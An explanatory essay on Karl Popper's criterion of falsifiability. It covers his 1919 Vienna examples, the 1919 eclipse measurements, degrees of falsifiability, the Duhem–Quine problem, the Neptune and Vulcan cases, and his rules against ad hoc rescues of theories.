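# Falsifiability and the objection to theories that can explain any outcome

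## What problem was falsifiability meant to solve?

A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The claim that all swans are white is falsifiable because a black swan would contradict it, while the forecast that it will rain or not rain tomorrow is not, because it fits any weather. Karl Popper (1902–1994), a philosopher from Vienna who later taught at the London School of Economics, proposed that falsifiability separates the theories of empirical science from everything else. He called the task of finding such a dividing line the demarcation problem. Popper also held that a theory's ability to explain whatever happens should count against it, although people tend to admire such theories.

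### Vienna in 1919

In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957), a lecture he gave at Cambridge in 1953, Popper described how he came to the problem. The Austrian Empire had collapsed, a revolution had followed, and students in Vienna were arguing about four new theories: Albert Einstein's theory of relativity, Karl Marx's theory of history, Sigmund Freud's psychoanalysis, and the "individual psychology" of Alfred Adler, who traced much of human conduct to feelings of inferiority. Popper, who turned seventeen in July 1919, had briefly been a Marxist, until he saw unarmed young socialists shot at a demonstration that Communists had engineered. According to Watkins (1997), the event turned him against the Marxist belief in revolutionary violence more than against the police. He also did unpaid work in the clinics Adler had set up for children in Vienna's working-class districts.

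Popper was bothered by the theories of Marx, Freud and Adler, and he eventually traced this to how easily their admirers found support for them. A Marxist could find confirmation on every page of a newspaper, in the news, in the slant of the reporting and in what the paper had left out. Even people's rejection of the theories seemed to confirm them, because a Marxist could attribute it to class interest and a Freudian to repression. Popper's objection was not simply that the theories were false, since few in his circle would have said they believed Einstein's theory to be true either. He also did not mind that they were less exact than physics.

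Popper recalled telling Adler about a child whose case did not seem to him particularly Adlerian. Adler immediately explained it by inferiority feelings, though he had never seen the child. Popper asked how he could be so sure. "Because of my thousandfold experience," Adler replied, and Popper answered that with this new case the experience had presumably become thousand-and-one-fold. Popper's point was that if Adler had interpreted each earlier case through his theory, as he had just interpreted this one, then those cases showed only that he could interpret them that way, and they gave the theory no more support than this one did.

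Popper's other illustration concerns a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian can attribute the first man's act to repression, perhaps of some part of his Oedipus complex (the young boy's desire for his mother and rivalry with his father), and the second man's to sublimation, the redirection of a drive towards a higher end. An Adlerian can attribute both acts to inferiority feelings: the first man needed to prove to himself that he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt the rescue. Popper could think of no human behaviour that either theory could not explain.

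Popper invented these examples and supplied the explanations himself, so they illustrate his charge but do not prove it against anything Freud or Adler wrote. A theory can also legitimately account for opposite acts if it specifies which circumstances lead to which act. Popper's objection applies if the theory leaves this open, so that the analyst can choose between repression and sublimation only after learning what the man did.

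### The eclipse test

Popper's contrasting example was Einstein's theory of gravitation, general relativity. It implies that light bends as it passes a heavy body, so a star whose light grazes the edge of the sun should appear slightly farther from the sun than it really is. The sun's glare hides such stars except during a total eclipse. Astronomers therefore photograph the stars around the eclipsed sun, photograph the same stars at night in another season, and measure how far the images have moved.

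*A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field* (Dyson, Eddington and Davidson, 1920) reported on two British expeditions to observe the eclipse of 29 May 1919, one to Sobral in Brazil and one to the island of Principe off West Africa. The expeditions were testing three possibilities for how far a star at the sun's edge would appear to move. If gravity does not affect light, the star should not move. If light falls as ordinary matter does under Newton's law, the star should move outwards by 0.87 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). On Einstein's theory, it should move outwards by 1.75 arcseconds, twice as far.

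The best photographs, from a 4-inch lens at Sobral, gave 1.98 arcseconds with a probable error of 0.12, meaning the true value had a roughly even chance of being within 0.12 of the measured one. Zero and the Newtonian value of 0.87 were both many times that distance away. The Principe team, working through cloud, got 1.61 with a probable error of 0.30, which also counts against both values, but less strongly. A third set of plates, from a wide-field "astrographic" telescope at Sobral, gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian value, and the astronomers gave this result little weight.

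Some philosophers and historians have attributed that last decision to bias, charging that Arthur Eddington, an enthusiast for relativity, threw out data that favoured Newton. Kennefick (2009), in *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse*, went through the surviving papers and found no sign that Eddington took part in analysing the Sobral plates. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, supervised that work and was sceptical of the theory. There was also reason to distrust the third instrument, because it had lost focus during the eclipse and the stars on its plates were streaky. A 1979 reanalysis of the plates with modern methods appears to vindicate the original judgement. Later eclipse measurements improved on those of 1919, and by the 1960s, according to the American Physical Society, most physicists accepted Einstein's figure.

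Popper cared most about the risk of refutation. A clear result of zero would have refuted Einstein's theory, and it would not have surprised anyone who had not heard of Einstein. Popper's argument did not depend on whether the instruments of 1919 could settle the question with certainty, because a theory is testable if some possible observation would contradict it.

In a footnote, Popper admitted that he had oversimplified slightly, because about half of the effect follows from classical physics if light consists of particles that behave like projectiles. Johann Georg von Soldner had published a value of about this size in 1804, and Einstein had calculated 0.87 arcseconds in 1911, before he had the final form of his theory. The bare prediction that starlight bends near the sun therefore carried less risk than Popper's main text suggests, since a Newtonian could also accept some bending. The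 greater risk was in predicting a specific amount. A good measurement of 0.87 arcseconds would have counted against Einstein's theory even though the stars had shifted in the predicted direction, and so would a much larger shift. Before the expedition left, Eddington's companion Edwin Cottingham asked what would happen if they found double the Einstein value, and Dyson told him that Eddington would go mad and Cottingham would have to come home alone.

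Popper wrote in his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, that what impressed him most was Einstein's statement that general relativity would be untenable if gravity did not shift the lines in the spectrum of light towards the red. Einstein had named in advance a result that would defeat him, which Popper thought Marx, Freud and Adler had never done. The evidence at the time complicates the example. Dyson and colleagues noted in their eclipse report that the astronomer Charles St. John had looked for the shift in sunlight and had not confirmed it. They wrote that the theory would need considerable modification if this disagreement turned out to be final, but they accepted Einstein's law of gravitation anyway. The theory survived a report very like the result Einstein had said would refute it, so stating a test in advance does not settle when a theory has failed it.

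### One black swan

Popper preferred refutation to confirmation because observations can contradict a universal statement, but no number of them can prove it. The statement "all swans are white" covers every swan, past, present and future. Someone who has seen ten thousand white swans cannot deduce that the next one is white, but someone who has seen one black swan can deduce that the statement is false. That last inference has the form that logicians call *modus tollens*: if all swans are white, then the swan on this lake is white; the swan on this lake is not white; therefore not all swans are white.

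The asymmetry is reversed for statements of existence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses the example "unicorns exist". Finding one unicorn would prove the statement, but failing to find any in one place never rules out a unicorn elsewhere. Laws of nature are like the statement about swans, and they can be rewritten as denials of existence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* takes up the example of the law of conservation of energy, which amounts to the statement that there is no perpetual motion machine. Popper could therefore describe a scientific law as a prohibition.

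Popper thought that the asymmetry also solved a much older problem. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, had asked what justifies induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Neither logic alone nor experience can justify it, because anyone who argues from experience that induction will keep working is already relying on induction. Yet science is full of universal laws, and scientists insist that only observation and experiment may decide whether to accept them, which seems incompatible with Hume's argument.

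In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of his *Logik der Forschung* (1934; in English *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, 1959), Popper accepted Hume's argument in full but denied that it does any damage. The conflict arises only for someone who demands that observation be able to establish a law as well as refute it. On Popper's account, a scientist guesses at a law, deduces consequences from it, and compares them with what happens. If a consequence fails, the scientist rejects the guess by ordinary deduction. If the consequences hold, the scientist keeps the guess for the time being but never infers that it is true, or even probable. In the 1953 lecture, he gave the example that the sun rises and sets every twenty-four hours, a "law" that people still quote as certain. It is false near the poles, and people for centuries considered Pytheas of Massalia, an ancient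 Greek traveller who reported the midnight sun, a liar.

Popper claimed to have solved the problem of induction. He did show how observation can constrain theories without any inference from instances to laws. It is less clear that he answered what most people mean by Hume's question, which is whether a theory's success in past tests gives any reason to expect it to hold tomorrow. He replied that relying on well-tested theories is rational because we have no better option. An engineer about to build a bridge might feel that this allows her to use a well-tested theory but gives her no reason to expect it to hold.

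### A criterion of science, not of meaning

In the early 1930s, Popper was arguing with the philosophers and scientists of the Vienna Circle, also called logical positivists. They wanted to rid philosophy of metaphysics, meaning claims about reality that no experience could settle. Their test was verifiability, which held that a statement has meaning only if observation could in principle establish its truth. Moritz Schlick, who led the Circle, required any genuine statement to be "capable of conclusive verification". Metaphysical sentences fail this requirement, so on this view they are strictly nonsense.

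Popper objected that the laws of physics also fail the positivists' test, because, as the swan example shows, no number of observations can verify a universal statement. In trying to annihilate metaphysics, he wrote, the positivists "annihilate natural science along with it". Schlick had seen the difficulty and accepted that a law of nature is not properly a statement but a prescription for forming statements. Popper thought this was an unacceptable result for a criterion that was supposed to protect science. He also thought the test would admit astrology, since astrologers can cite a huge stock of horoscopes and biographies as observational support.

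Popper said he meant falsifiability to draw a line within meaningful language, with intelligible statements on both sides, and he protested for decades when readers took it as a replacement test of meaning. Logic supports his account. A sentence and its denial are either both meaningful or both nonsense ("Socrates is identical" and "Socrates is not identical" are both nonsense), but one can be falsifiable when the other is not. "All swans are white" is falsifiable, but its denial, "somewhere there is a swan that is not white", is not, because no search could ever rule such a swan out. If falsifiability were a test of meaning, the first sentence would be meaningful and its denial would be nonsense.

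Popper thought an unfalsifiable idea could be meaningful and valuable. His examples included atomism, which was speculation long before anyone could test it, and the theory that the moon causes the tides. He traced the tidal theory to astrological lore and thought Galileo rejected it for that reason. He did not doubt that much of what Freud and Adler described was important and might one day belong to a testable psychology. He denied only that, in the meantime, evidence could support their theories in the way it supports physics.

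### Which problem came first?

Popper's account of setting out in 1919, as a young man in Vienna, to separate Einstein's theory from those of Marx, Freud and Adler comes from a lecture he gave in 1953, more than thirty years after the events. In a short text of 1933 and the book of 1934, he instead described the demarcation problem as distinguishing empirical science from metaphysics and, in the book, also from mathematics and logic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008) points out, neither text mentions pseudoscience, meaning doctrine that is presented as reliable knowledge but lacks the standing of science. Popper later insisted in *Unended Quest* that pseudoscience had been his first concern and that he extended the criterion to metaphysics only afterwards.

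The surviving papers do not support Popper's account. Ter Hark (2004), in *Popper, Otto Selz, and the Rise of Evolutionary Epistemology*, found no document that establishes what Popper's solution was in 1919, and no trace of the demarcation problem in his earliest manuscripts from the 1920s. In a 1927 thesis on habit and the experience of rules in education, Popper described his method as "essentially inductive", although he later claimed to have rejected induction by about that time. The conversation with Adler may still have happened, and Popper may have felt a private unease as a boy that he did not write down. But the evidence suggests that the older Popper arranged his memories around a theory he had worked out after these events.

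The order matters because the two problems are different. One is to separate scientific statements from those of metaphysics, mathematics and logic, which one can attempt by looking at their logical form. Metaphysicians need not claim to be doing science, and a theorem is no worse because no observation could refute it. The other problem is that, in Popper's view, Marxists and psychoanalysts claimed the authority of science while treating every event as support for their theories. That complaint is largely about how people handle a theory. Popper offered a single criterion for both problems, but in the strict form he set out in 1934, it applies only to statements.

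## What does it mean for a theory to be falsifiable?

Popper defined falsifiability exactly in *Falsifiability*, the fourth chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. His definition concerns the logical relation between a theory and possible reports of observable events, including reports that are false or that no one can yet make.

### Basic statements

Popper called these reports "basic statements". Each is a claim that an observable event is occurring at a particular place and time, for example that there is a raven in this garden now. Any suitably placed observer must be able to check the event. Popper thought a phrase about the position and movement of large physical bodies could replace "observable", so the word need not refer to anyone's private sensations.

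A basic statement must also assert that something is there. "There is no raven in this garden now" is not basic, although anyone can check it. This restriction is needed because a universal law never implies by itself that anything exists. "All ravens are black" implies only that this garden contains either no ravens or only black ones, which is true of every garden without ravens. If statements like that counted as tests, "all ravens are black" and "all ravens are white" would both pass in any garden without ravens.

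Basic statements include every conceivable report of this kind, so many are false and many contradict one another. Popper's example in *Realism and the Aim of Science* (1983) is a report that a black swan stood in front of the statue of Empress Elizabeth in the Volksgarten, a park in Vienna, between ten and eleven in the morning on 16 May 1934. The report is false, but it contradicts "all swans are white", which is all the definition requires.

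Newton's laws do not imply where Mars will be tonight unless an astronomer adds where Mars was earlier and how fast it was moving. Popper called such additions initial conditions. The need for them is a problem for one of the simpler definitions he first considered, which calls a theory empirical if statements about particular things follow from it.

Requiring only that a theory yield statements about particular things once someone has added initial conditions is too weak, because tautologies qualify. "Here is a raven" follows from "twice two is four" and "here is a black raven", though the arithmetic contributes nothing. A stricter criterion requires that more follow from the theory and the initial conditions together than from the initial conditions alone. This excludes the arithmetic but still admits metaphysics. "Every occurrence has a cause" and "a catastrophe is occurring here" together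 imply that this catastrophe has a cause, which the second statement alone does not imply. Yet the claim that every occurrence has a cause is not falsifiable, because nobody could observe that a catastrophe had no cause.

A theory must therefore add something observable. Suppose a theory, together with the fact that there is a pointer on a certain dial, implies that the pointer is moving. The theory then contradicts the basic statement that there is a pointer at rest on that dial. Popper concluded that requiring a theory to make new observable predictions amounts to requiring that some possible observation would contradict it.

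He therefore defined a theory as falsifiable if it unambiguously divides all possible basic statements into two classes, each with at least one member. The first class contains the statements that are inconsistent with the theory, which are its potential falsifiers. The second contains the statements that are consistent with the theory, which it permits.

Anyone who accepts a theory must hold that all its potential falsifiers are false, but need not hold that the statements it permits are true. Those statements could not all be true, since many contradict one another. A falsifiable law has infinitely many potential falsifiers because it applies to all places and times. A law that prohibits a black swan in the Volksgarten also prohibits one everywhere else.

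### Statements that fit every observation

A tautology, such as the forecast that it will rain or not rain tomorrow, has no potential falsifiers. A contradiction rules out every basic statement, because any statement follows from a contradiction, including the denial of each basic statement. Popper often shortened his definition to the requirement that a theory have at least one potential falsifier. A contradiction meets that requirement, so he also demanded consistency. He thought this case showed an advantage of looking for falsifiers, because if a theory gained support whenever one of its consequences turned out to be true, every observation would support a contradiction.

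Purely existential statements, which give no place or time, are unfalsifiable for the reason shown by the unicorn example. One of Popper's examples is "there is a ceremony whose exact performance forces the devil to appear". A failed performance would not refute this, because the performers might have left out some essential detail. Scientists do make claims about what exists, but usually within a larger theory. Chemists searched in vain for an element with atomic number 72 until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. They then found the element, hafnium. Popper held that an existential statement, though unfalsifiable on its own, can add to what a theory prohibits when it is part of that theory.

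"Every metal has a solvent" combines the universal and existential forms, since it means that for every metal there exists some solvent. Observation cannot prove this statement, because there may be metals nobody has tested. Observation cannot refute it either, because a metal that has survived every liquid in the laboratory might dissolve in one nobody has tried. "Every event has a cause" is unfalsifiable for the same reason.

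Some readers took Popper to mean that all statements of this mixed form are unfalsifiable, and he corrected them with an example about tossing a penny. "For every toss that gives heads, there is a toss immediately after it that gives tails" also has the mixed form, but two heads in a row would refute it. The statement about metals cannot be refuted because it puts no limit on the search for a solvent.

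Popper made the same point with two conjectures about prime numbers, counting a conjecture as testable if checking a finite number of cases could refute it. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In Popper's version, for every natural number *x* there is a natural number *y* such that *x + y* and *(2 + x) − y* are both prime. The twin-prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 5 and 7. Popper's version of it only changes the minus sign to a plus, so that *x + y* and *(2 + x) + y* must both be prime. If *x* is 4, then *y* = 1 works for both conjectures, giving 5 and 5 for the first and 5 and 7 for the second.

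The two conjectures differ in whether a failed search for a suitable *y* can refute them. In Goldbach's conjecture, *y* cannot be larger than *x*, because *(2 + x) − y* would then be less than 2 and could not be prime. The search therefore ends after *x* attempts, and if they all fail, the conjecture is false. In the twin-prime conjecture, *y* can be arbitrarily large, so no finite search can refute it. The two statements use the same vocabulary and almost the same grammar, so neither vocabulary nor grammar can be what makes a statement testable.

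Probability statements gave Popper more trouble, because physics is full of them. If a coin has a probability of one half of landing heads, a run of a thousand heads has a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>301</sup>. That is not zero, so strictly speaking the hypothesis permits the run. Popper accepted that probability statements are unfalsifiable by logic alone, and he saw that someone could therefore "explain" any regularity as a long run of luck. Given enough time, for example, particles moving at random would for a while happen to move just as the law of gravity requires.

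Popper's solution was a methodological rule that scientists should never explain a reproducible regularity as an accumulation of accidents. If experimenters can repeatedly produce the same departure from the predicted frequencies, they should treat the probability hypothesis as refuted. He thought physicists already worked this way. But the rule is a decision about how to use probability hypotheses, and without it his logical criterion would exclude a large part of physics.

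Popper classed "all human actions are selfish" as unfalsifiable, even though it has the same form as "all swans are white". No apparently altruistic act can refute the claim, because its defender can always suppose a hidden selfish motive. If someone gives away a fortune, the defender can suppose that they wanted admiration, and if they did so in secret, that they wanted to feel virtuous.

The claim that every act is selfish can't be tested if its defender uses the act itself as the only evidence for a selfish motive, because no act could then count against the claim. A psychologist could make it testable by connecting the motive with other behaviour. She might predict that people who help a sufferer only to relieve their own distress will walk away if walking away relieves it just as well. This narrower claim could turn out to be false.

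### Redefining the swan

"All swans are white" can become unfalsifiable in a similar way. Popper imagined someone who is shown a black swan and replies that it cannot be a swan because swans are essentially white. For this person, "a black swan stood in the Volksgarten" no longer describes a possible event, so neither it nor any other report of a non-white swan is a potential falsifier. The wording has not changed, but the statement is now true by definition.

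Popper concluded that a statement is falsifiable only relative to a given class of basic statements. He therefore asked anyone who presents a theory as empirical to describe at least some conditions under which they would regard it as falsified.

*Falsifiability* gives a more realistic example. The philosopher Hans Cornelius held that the melting point of lead, which he gave as about 335 °C, is part of the definition of "lead". On this view, a metal that resembled lead in every other way but melted at a different temperature would not be lead, so no experiment could refute the statement. Popper replied that the scientific claim is about the element with atomic number 82. If that element melted at some other temperature, the claim would be false, whatever people called the element.

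Popper admitted that the logical form of a set of statements does not show whether they are definitions or hypotheses. That depends on what their supporters do when an observation seems to contradict them. He therefore added rules of method to his logical definition of falsifiability, including a ban on quietly changing what words mean and limits on using auxiliary hypotheses to rescue a theory.

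### Falsifiable and falsified

In his 1982 introduction to *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper complained that critics had confused two senses of "falsifiable". In his technical sense, a theory is falsifiable if some possible basic statement contradicts it. In the other sense, it is falsifiable if experiment could prove conclusively that it is false. Popper held that every empirical theory is falsifiable in the technical sense and that no theory is conclusively refutable.

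As early as 1934, Popper wrote that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced" (*Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, 1959). A defender can always say that the experimental results are unreliable, or that the conflict is only apparent and will disappear as understanding improves. Popper noted that supporters of Newton had often used both arguments against Einstein. The fact that nobody can conclusively refute a theory is therefore no objection to his definition of falsifiability. For example, astronomers kept Einstein's law of gravitation when St. John failed to find the red shift, but the theory was still falsifiable in the technical sense.

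Popper held that a refutation can be strong even without conclusive proof. His example was J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, in which positive charge was spread throughout. Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles, which are small and positively charged, at very thin gold leaf, and about one in 20,000 bounced back. Their teacher, Ernest Rutherford, who had accepted Thomson's model, later wrote that the result was nearly as hard to believe as a heavy artillery shell bouncing back off a sheet of tissue paper. Popper pointed out that it is logically possible for tissue paper to send back a shell, so the result did not strictly disprove the model. Rutherford and Bohr nevertheless concluded that physics needed a new theory, and Rutherford proposed that an atom has a nucleus.

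Popper also set conditions for judging a theory falsified. Scientists must accept a basic statement that contradicts it, but one stray report is not enough because it may be a mistake. They must also find a reproducible effect, and the hypothesis that describes this effect must itself survive testing. In *Falsifiability*, Popper gave the example that the hypothesis that there is a family of white ravens in the New York zoo is enough to refute "all ravens are black", because other people can go and look.

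The biologist Joseph Woodger asked how many times someone must actually reproduce an effect before it counts as reproducible. Popper answered that in some cases the number is zero, as long as other people have some way to test the claim. Suppose someone claims that a zoo has ravens, and a visitor who comes to check hears that they have died. He can still question witnesses and examine documents.

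Scientists can also test the basic statements themselves, by deducing further statements from them and checking those. This process has no natural end, so at some point scientists must decide to accept a statement and stop. Popper compared this decision to a jury's verdict. The jury follows rules designed to find the truth, and the court can act on the verdict, but the verdict is not true just because the jury reached it.

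Falsification works only if scientists can agree on what they have observed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection based on the work of Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, who argued that what people observe depends partly on the theories they already hold. If supporters of rival theories consistently disagree about which basic statements to accept, no experiment can decide between them. Popper himself wrote that science would collapse if scientists could no longer agree on basic statements. The 1919 eclipse was an easier case because supporters of both theories could measure the same photographic plates, though the astronomers still had to decide which plates to trust.

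### Degrees of falsifiability

Popper also wanted to compare theories by how much they prohibit. He could not do so by counting potential falsifiers, since every falsifiable theory has infinitely many. Instead, he called one theory more falsifiable than another if it has all the other theory's potential falsifiers and some additional ones. He illustrated this with four possible laws:

- *p*: All heavenly bodies that move in closed orbits move in circles.
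- *q*: All planets move in circles.
- *r*: All heavenly bodies that move in closed orbits move in ellipses.
- *s*: All planets move in ellipses.

A circle is a special kind of ellipse, and planets are only some of the heavenly bodies, so *p* is the most falsifiable of the four laws and *s* the least. A comet with an elongated elliptical orbit would contradict *p* but none of the others. A planet with such an orbit would contradict both *p* and *q*. A law is therefore more falsifiable if it covers more things or describes them more precisely. But this method cannot rank *q* against *r*, because the planet with the elliptical orbit would contradict *q* but not *r*, while a comet with an egg-shaped orbit would contradict *r* but not *q*.

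Popper's second method was to ask how many observations it takes to contradict a hypothesis. Suppose an astronomer knows the plane in which a planet moves and thinks that its orbit is a circle. The equation of a circle is (*x* − *a*)² + (*y* − *b*)² = *r*², where *a* and *b* give the position of the centre and *r* is the radius. Three observed positions are enough to determine *a*, *b* and *r*, so the astronomer can draw a circle through the first three and needs at least a fourth to find out if she is wrong.

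An ellipse requires five numbers: two for the position of its centre, two for its length and width, and one for the direction it points. Five positions determine the ellipse, so only a sixth can contradict it. Popper called the number of positions needed to determine the curve the dimension of the hypothesis. The dimension is three for a circle, four for a parabola and five for an ellipse, and a hypothesis with a lower dimension is more falsifiable. This let him compare circles with parabolas, which he could not do with the first method because neither kind of curve includes the other.

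These figures are slightly idealised. Three positions in a straight line would rule out both a circle and an ellipse, because a straight line never crosses either curve more than twice. Popper's dimension actually counts the quantities that someone can adjust to fit the data, which is a useful but rough guide to how flexible a hypothesis is.

Popper thought this helped to explain how Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses. Kepler started with circles because he believed in the perfection of the heavens, but the circle hypothesis also happened to be easy to refute. Popper considered its clear refutation Kepler's first real success. He suggested that Kepler might have got no result at all if he had begun with a more flexible curve.

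### Idle additions

One problem with this definition, known as the tacking problem, is that a falsifiable theory remains falsifiable when any untestable claim is added to it. Suppose someone combines Newton's theory of gravitation with the claim that a certain ceremony forces the devil to appear. Any observation that contradicts Newton's theory also contradicts the combination, so the combination is falsifiable and, by Popper's criterion, belongs to empirical science.

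Popper responded to the problem of joining testable and untestable statements in a note to *Falsifiability*. He thought it was serious for philosophers who wanted a test of meaning, because a meaningful sentence joined to a meaningless one would count as meaningful. He considered it harmless to his own criterion. Empirical theories, including Newton's, may contain metaphysical elements, and he knew of no fixed rule for removing them. But if someone restates a theory as a testable part joined to an untestable part, scientists can drop the untestable part.

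His account of degrees of falsifiability helps identify such a part. Adding the ceremony to Newton's theory gives it no new potential falsifiers, so the combination is no more falsifiable than Newton's theory alone. An idle claim is easy to spot when it is a separate sentence, but it may also be built into the theory. Newton believed in absolute rest, although his laws give the same predictions for a solar system at rest as for one drifting through space at constant velocity. Before physicists could remove this idea, they had to work out how to state the laws of motion without it.

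## Can a theory always be saved from a failed prediction?

An astronomer who uses Newton's laws to predict a planet's position also needs information about the solar system. If the prediction fails, a defender of Newton can blame that information instead of the laws.

### The Duhem–Quine argument

The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, set out the difficulty in the early 1900s. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, restates it using Newton's theory, which consists of three laws of motion and the law of gravity. Call these four laws together *T*. To calculate an orbit, an astronomer must add auxiliary hypotheses, which are further assumptions needed to draw a prediction from a theory. She might assume that only gravity acts on the planets, that the sun is much heavier than they are, and that she has not overlooked any large bodies. Call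 these assumptions *A*. The argument then runs:

1. If *T* and *A* are both true, astronomers will observe *O*.
2. Astronomers do not observe *O*.
3. Therefore *T* and *A* are not both true.

This is *modus tollens*, the same inference by which a black swan refutes "all swans are white". But here it refutes only the combination. One of Newton's laws may be false, or the astronomer may have overlooked a planet, and we cannot tell which by logic alone.

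The auxiliary hypotheses also include theories about instruments and measurements. Duhem's example was Otto Wiener's experiment on polarised light, whose waves all vibrate in one direction. Franz Neumann had made a claim about that direction. Wiener calculated that if Neumann was right, a beam reflected from a glass plate should interfere with the incoming beam to form light and dark bands. No bands appeared, so Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light depends on the kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that someone could keep Neumann's claim by assuming that brightness depends on potential energy instead.

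Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who cannot dissect the patient and must infer the cause of an illness from its effects on the whole body. A watchmaker, by contrast, can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

For the same reason, Duhem denied that a single experiment could prove which of two theories is true. Newton thought light consists of particles, and his theory implied that it travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. François Arago, another French physicist, thought such a result would refute the idea that light consists of particles. Duhem replied that the result refuted only Newton's system of optics as a whole, which included assumptions about how water attracts the particles. He thought physicists could have built a different particle theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had cared to try.

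Duhem limited his claim to physics, and Gillies thinks it applies to only part of physics. According to Kepler's first law, each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. If astronomers record many positions of a planet and no such ellipse fits them, they have refuted the law without using a theory of forces. They still have to trust their telescopes, but they rely on far fewer assumptions than someone testing Newton's law of gravity.

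The American philosopher Quine (1951) went much further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, arguing that experience tests all our knowledge together, including mathematics and logic. "Any statement can be held true come what may", he wrote, if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere. Someone who sees no brick houses on Elm Street could still believe they are there by supposing that she is hallucinating. Quine also held that no statement is safe from revision, and gave the example of a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the law of excluded middle, the logical principle that every statement is either true or false.

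Gillies objects that a scientist never tests the whole of knowledge at once. The astronomers who calculated the orbit of Uranus used many assumptions, but none about how bees make honey. When their prediction failed, they had no reason to reconsider what they believed about bees.

Critics have often credited Duhem with Quine's stronger claim, that a defender can always save a theory by making changes elsewhere. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that this is a mistake because the claim does not follow from Duhem's argument. The argument shows only that *T* may still be true after the prediction fails. To save *T*, its defender must replace *A* with other assumptions that fit what astronomers observed.

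There is always a trivial way to save a theory from a failed prediction. A defender of Newton could add the assumption that "if Newton's laws are true, Uranus moves as astronomers have seen it move". Together with Newton's laws, this implies the observed motion, but it gives no cause for the motion and predicts nothing else. Logic does not guarantee that a better assumption exists.

### Neptune and Vulcan

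By the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus, then the most distant known planet, was not following the path they had calculated for it. John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France each suggested that an unknown planet was pulling it off course, and calculated that planet's mass and position from the deviations. In September 1846, astronomers in Berlin found Neptune 52 arcminutes from the predicted place, less than twice the width of the full moon. This was partly luck, since both men had put the planet much too far from the sun.

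Le Verrier later found a similar problem with Mercury. Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the sun, moves slowly around the sun. The pull of the other planets accounts for most of this movement, but Le Verrier announced in 1859 that a small part was unexplained. In 1898 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb put that part at 41.24 arcseconds per century, give or take 2.09, which is less than an eightieth of a degree.

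Le Verrier again proposed an unknown body, this time between Mercury and the sun. A French country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported seeing a small dark disc cross the sun, and Le Verrier believed him. The supposed planet became known as Vulcan. Other people reported sightings over the next two decades, but nobody could find Vulcan where astronomers calculated it should be.

Astronomers tried other repairs. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens slightly faster with distance, so that the exponent in Newton's law is 2.00000016 instead of 2. This would account for Mercury's orbit, but it turned out to conflict with the motion of the moon. Hugo von Seeliger suggested that the cause was dust near the sun. In 1915 Einstein explained the remainder with general relativity, which according to Gillies gives a value of 42.89 arcseconds per century. This is within Newcomb's margin of error,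 and Einstein got it without adding an unseen planet or adjusting a number.

Le Verrier made the same kind of proposal twice, and it succeeded only once. If the Neptune hypothesis was reasonable before anyone had seen the planet, its later success cannot be the reason. Astronomers already had grounds to doubt that they knew all the planets, because William Herschel had discovered Uranus only in 1781. Le Verrier also predicted where the new planet would be, so astronomers knew where to look. If he had said only that something unknown was disturbing Uranus, he would have removed the conflict with Newton's laws equally well, but no search could have shown that he was wrong.

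By this standard, Vulcan was also a reasonable proposal, since astronomers could look for it near the sun. It would have become a bad one if Le Verrier's followers had responded to the failed searches by declaring Vulcan invisible. *Evidence and Elimination* (Costa, 2025) also judges both cases by a single standard, but states it in terms of probability.

### Popper's rule for auxiliary hypotheses

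Popper discussed ways of saving a theory from a failed prediction in *Falsifiability*, as part of his reply to conventionalism. Conventionalists, including Poincaré and the German philosopher Hugo Dingler, held that the basic laws of physics are conventions that scientists choose for their simplicity. For example, physicists call a clock accurate only if its movements agree with the laws of mechanics. A conventionalist can therefore argue that no clock could provide evidence against those laws.

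Popper thought that this philosophy was consistent and unlikely to be refuted by argument. He rejected it because he wanted to make discoveries, and so he welcomed experiments that threatened accepted theories. Dingler, by contrast, wanted a system of knowledge with secure foundations, and he called the new physics of his time the "total collapse of science".

Popper listed four ways of saving a theory, which he called "conventionalist stratagems":

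- adding an ad hoc hypothesis, which removes the conflict with the evidence and does nothing else
- changing the definitions that connect the theory's terms with observable things
- dismissing the experimenter as unreliable or even as a liar
- dismissing the theorist as not clever enough to see how the theory and the evidence fit together

Three of these can be legitimate. Popper thought that physicists were sometimes right to distrust people who reported occult phenomena. In 1919, the astronomers at Sobral gave little weight to the photographs from one telescope, but they had evidence that it had lost focus.

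Popper therefore proposed rules to distinguish honest ways of saving a theory from evasions. Scientists may change a definition, but they must then treat the result as a new theory and test it again. They may reject a repeatable experiment only on the basis of further experiments. They may ignore a promise that someone will one day show how the theory accounts for the result. Popper's example was Dingler's belief that physicists would eventually derive the theory of electricity from Newton's theory of gravitation.

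Popper's rule was that scientists should accept an auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the whole system more falsifiable. He praised Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle, which says that no two electrons in an atom can be in the same state. This greatly restricts how electrons can be arranged, so adding it to a theory of the atom rules out many possible observations. Popper made an exception for minor assumptions about single events, such as that a measurement nobody can repeat was a mistake.

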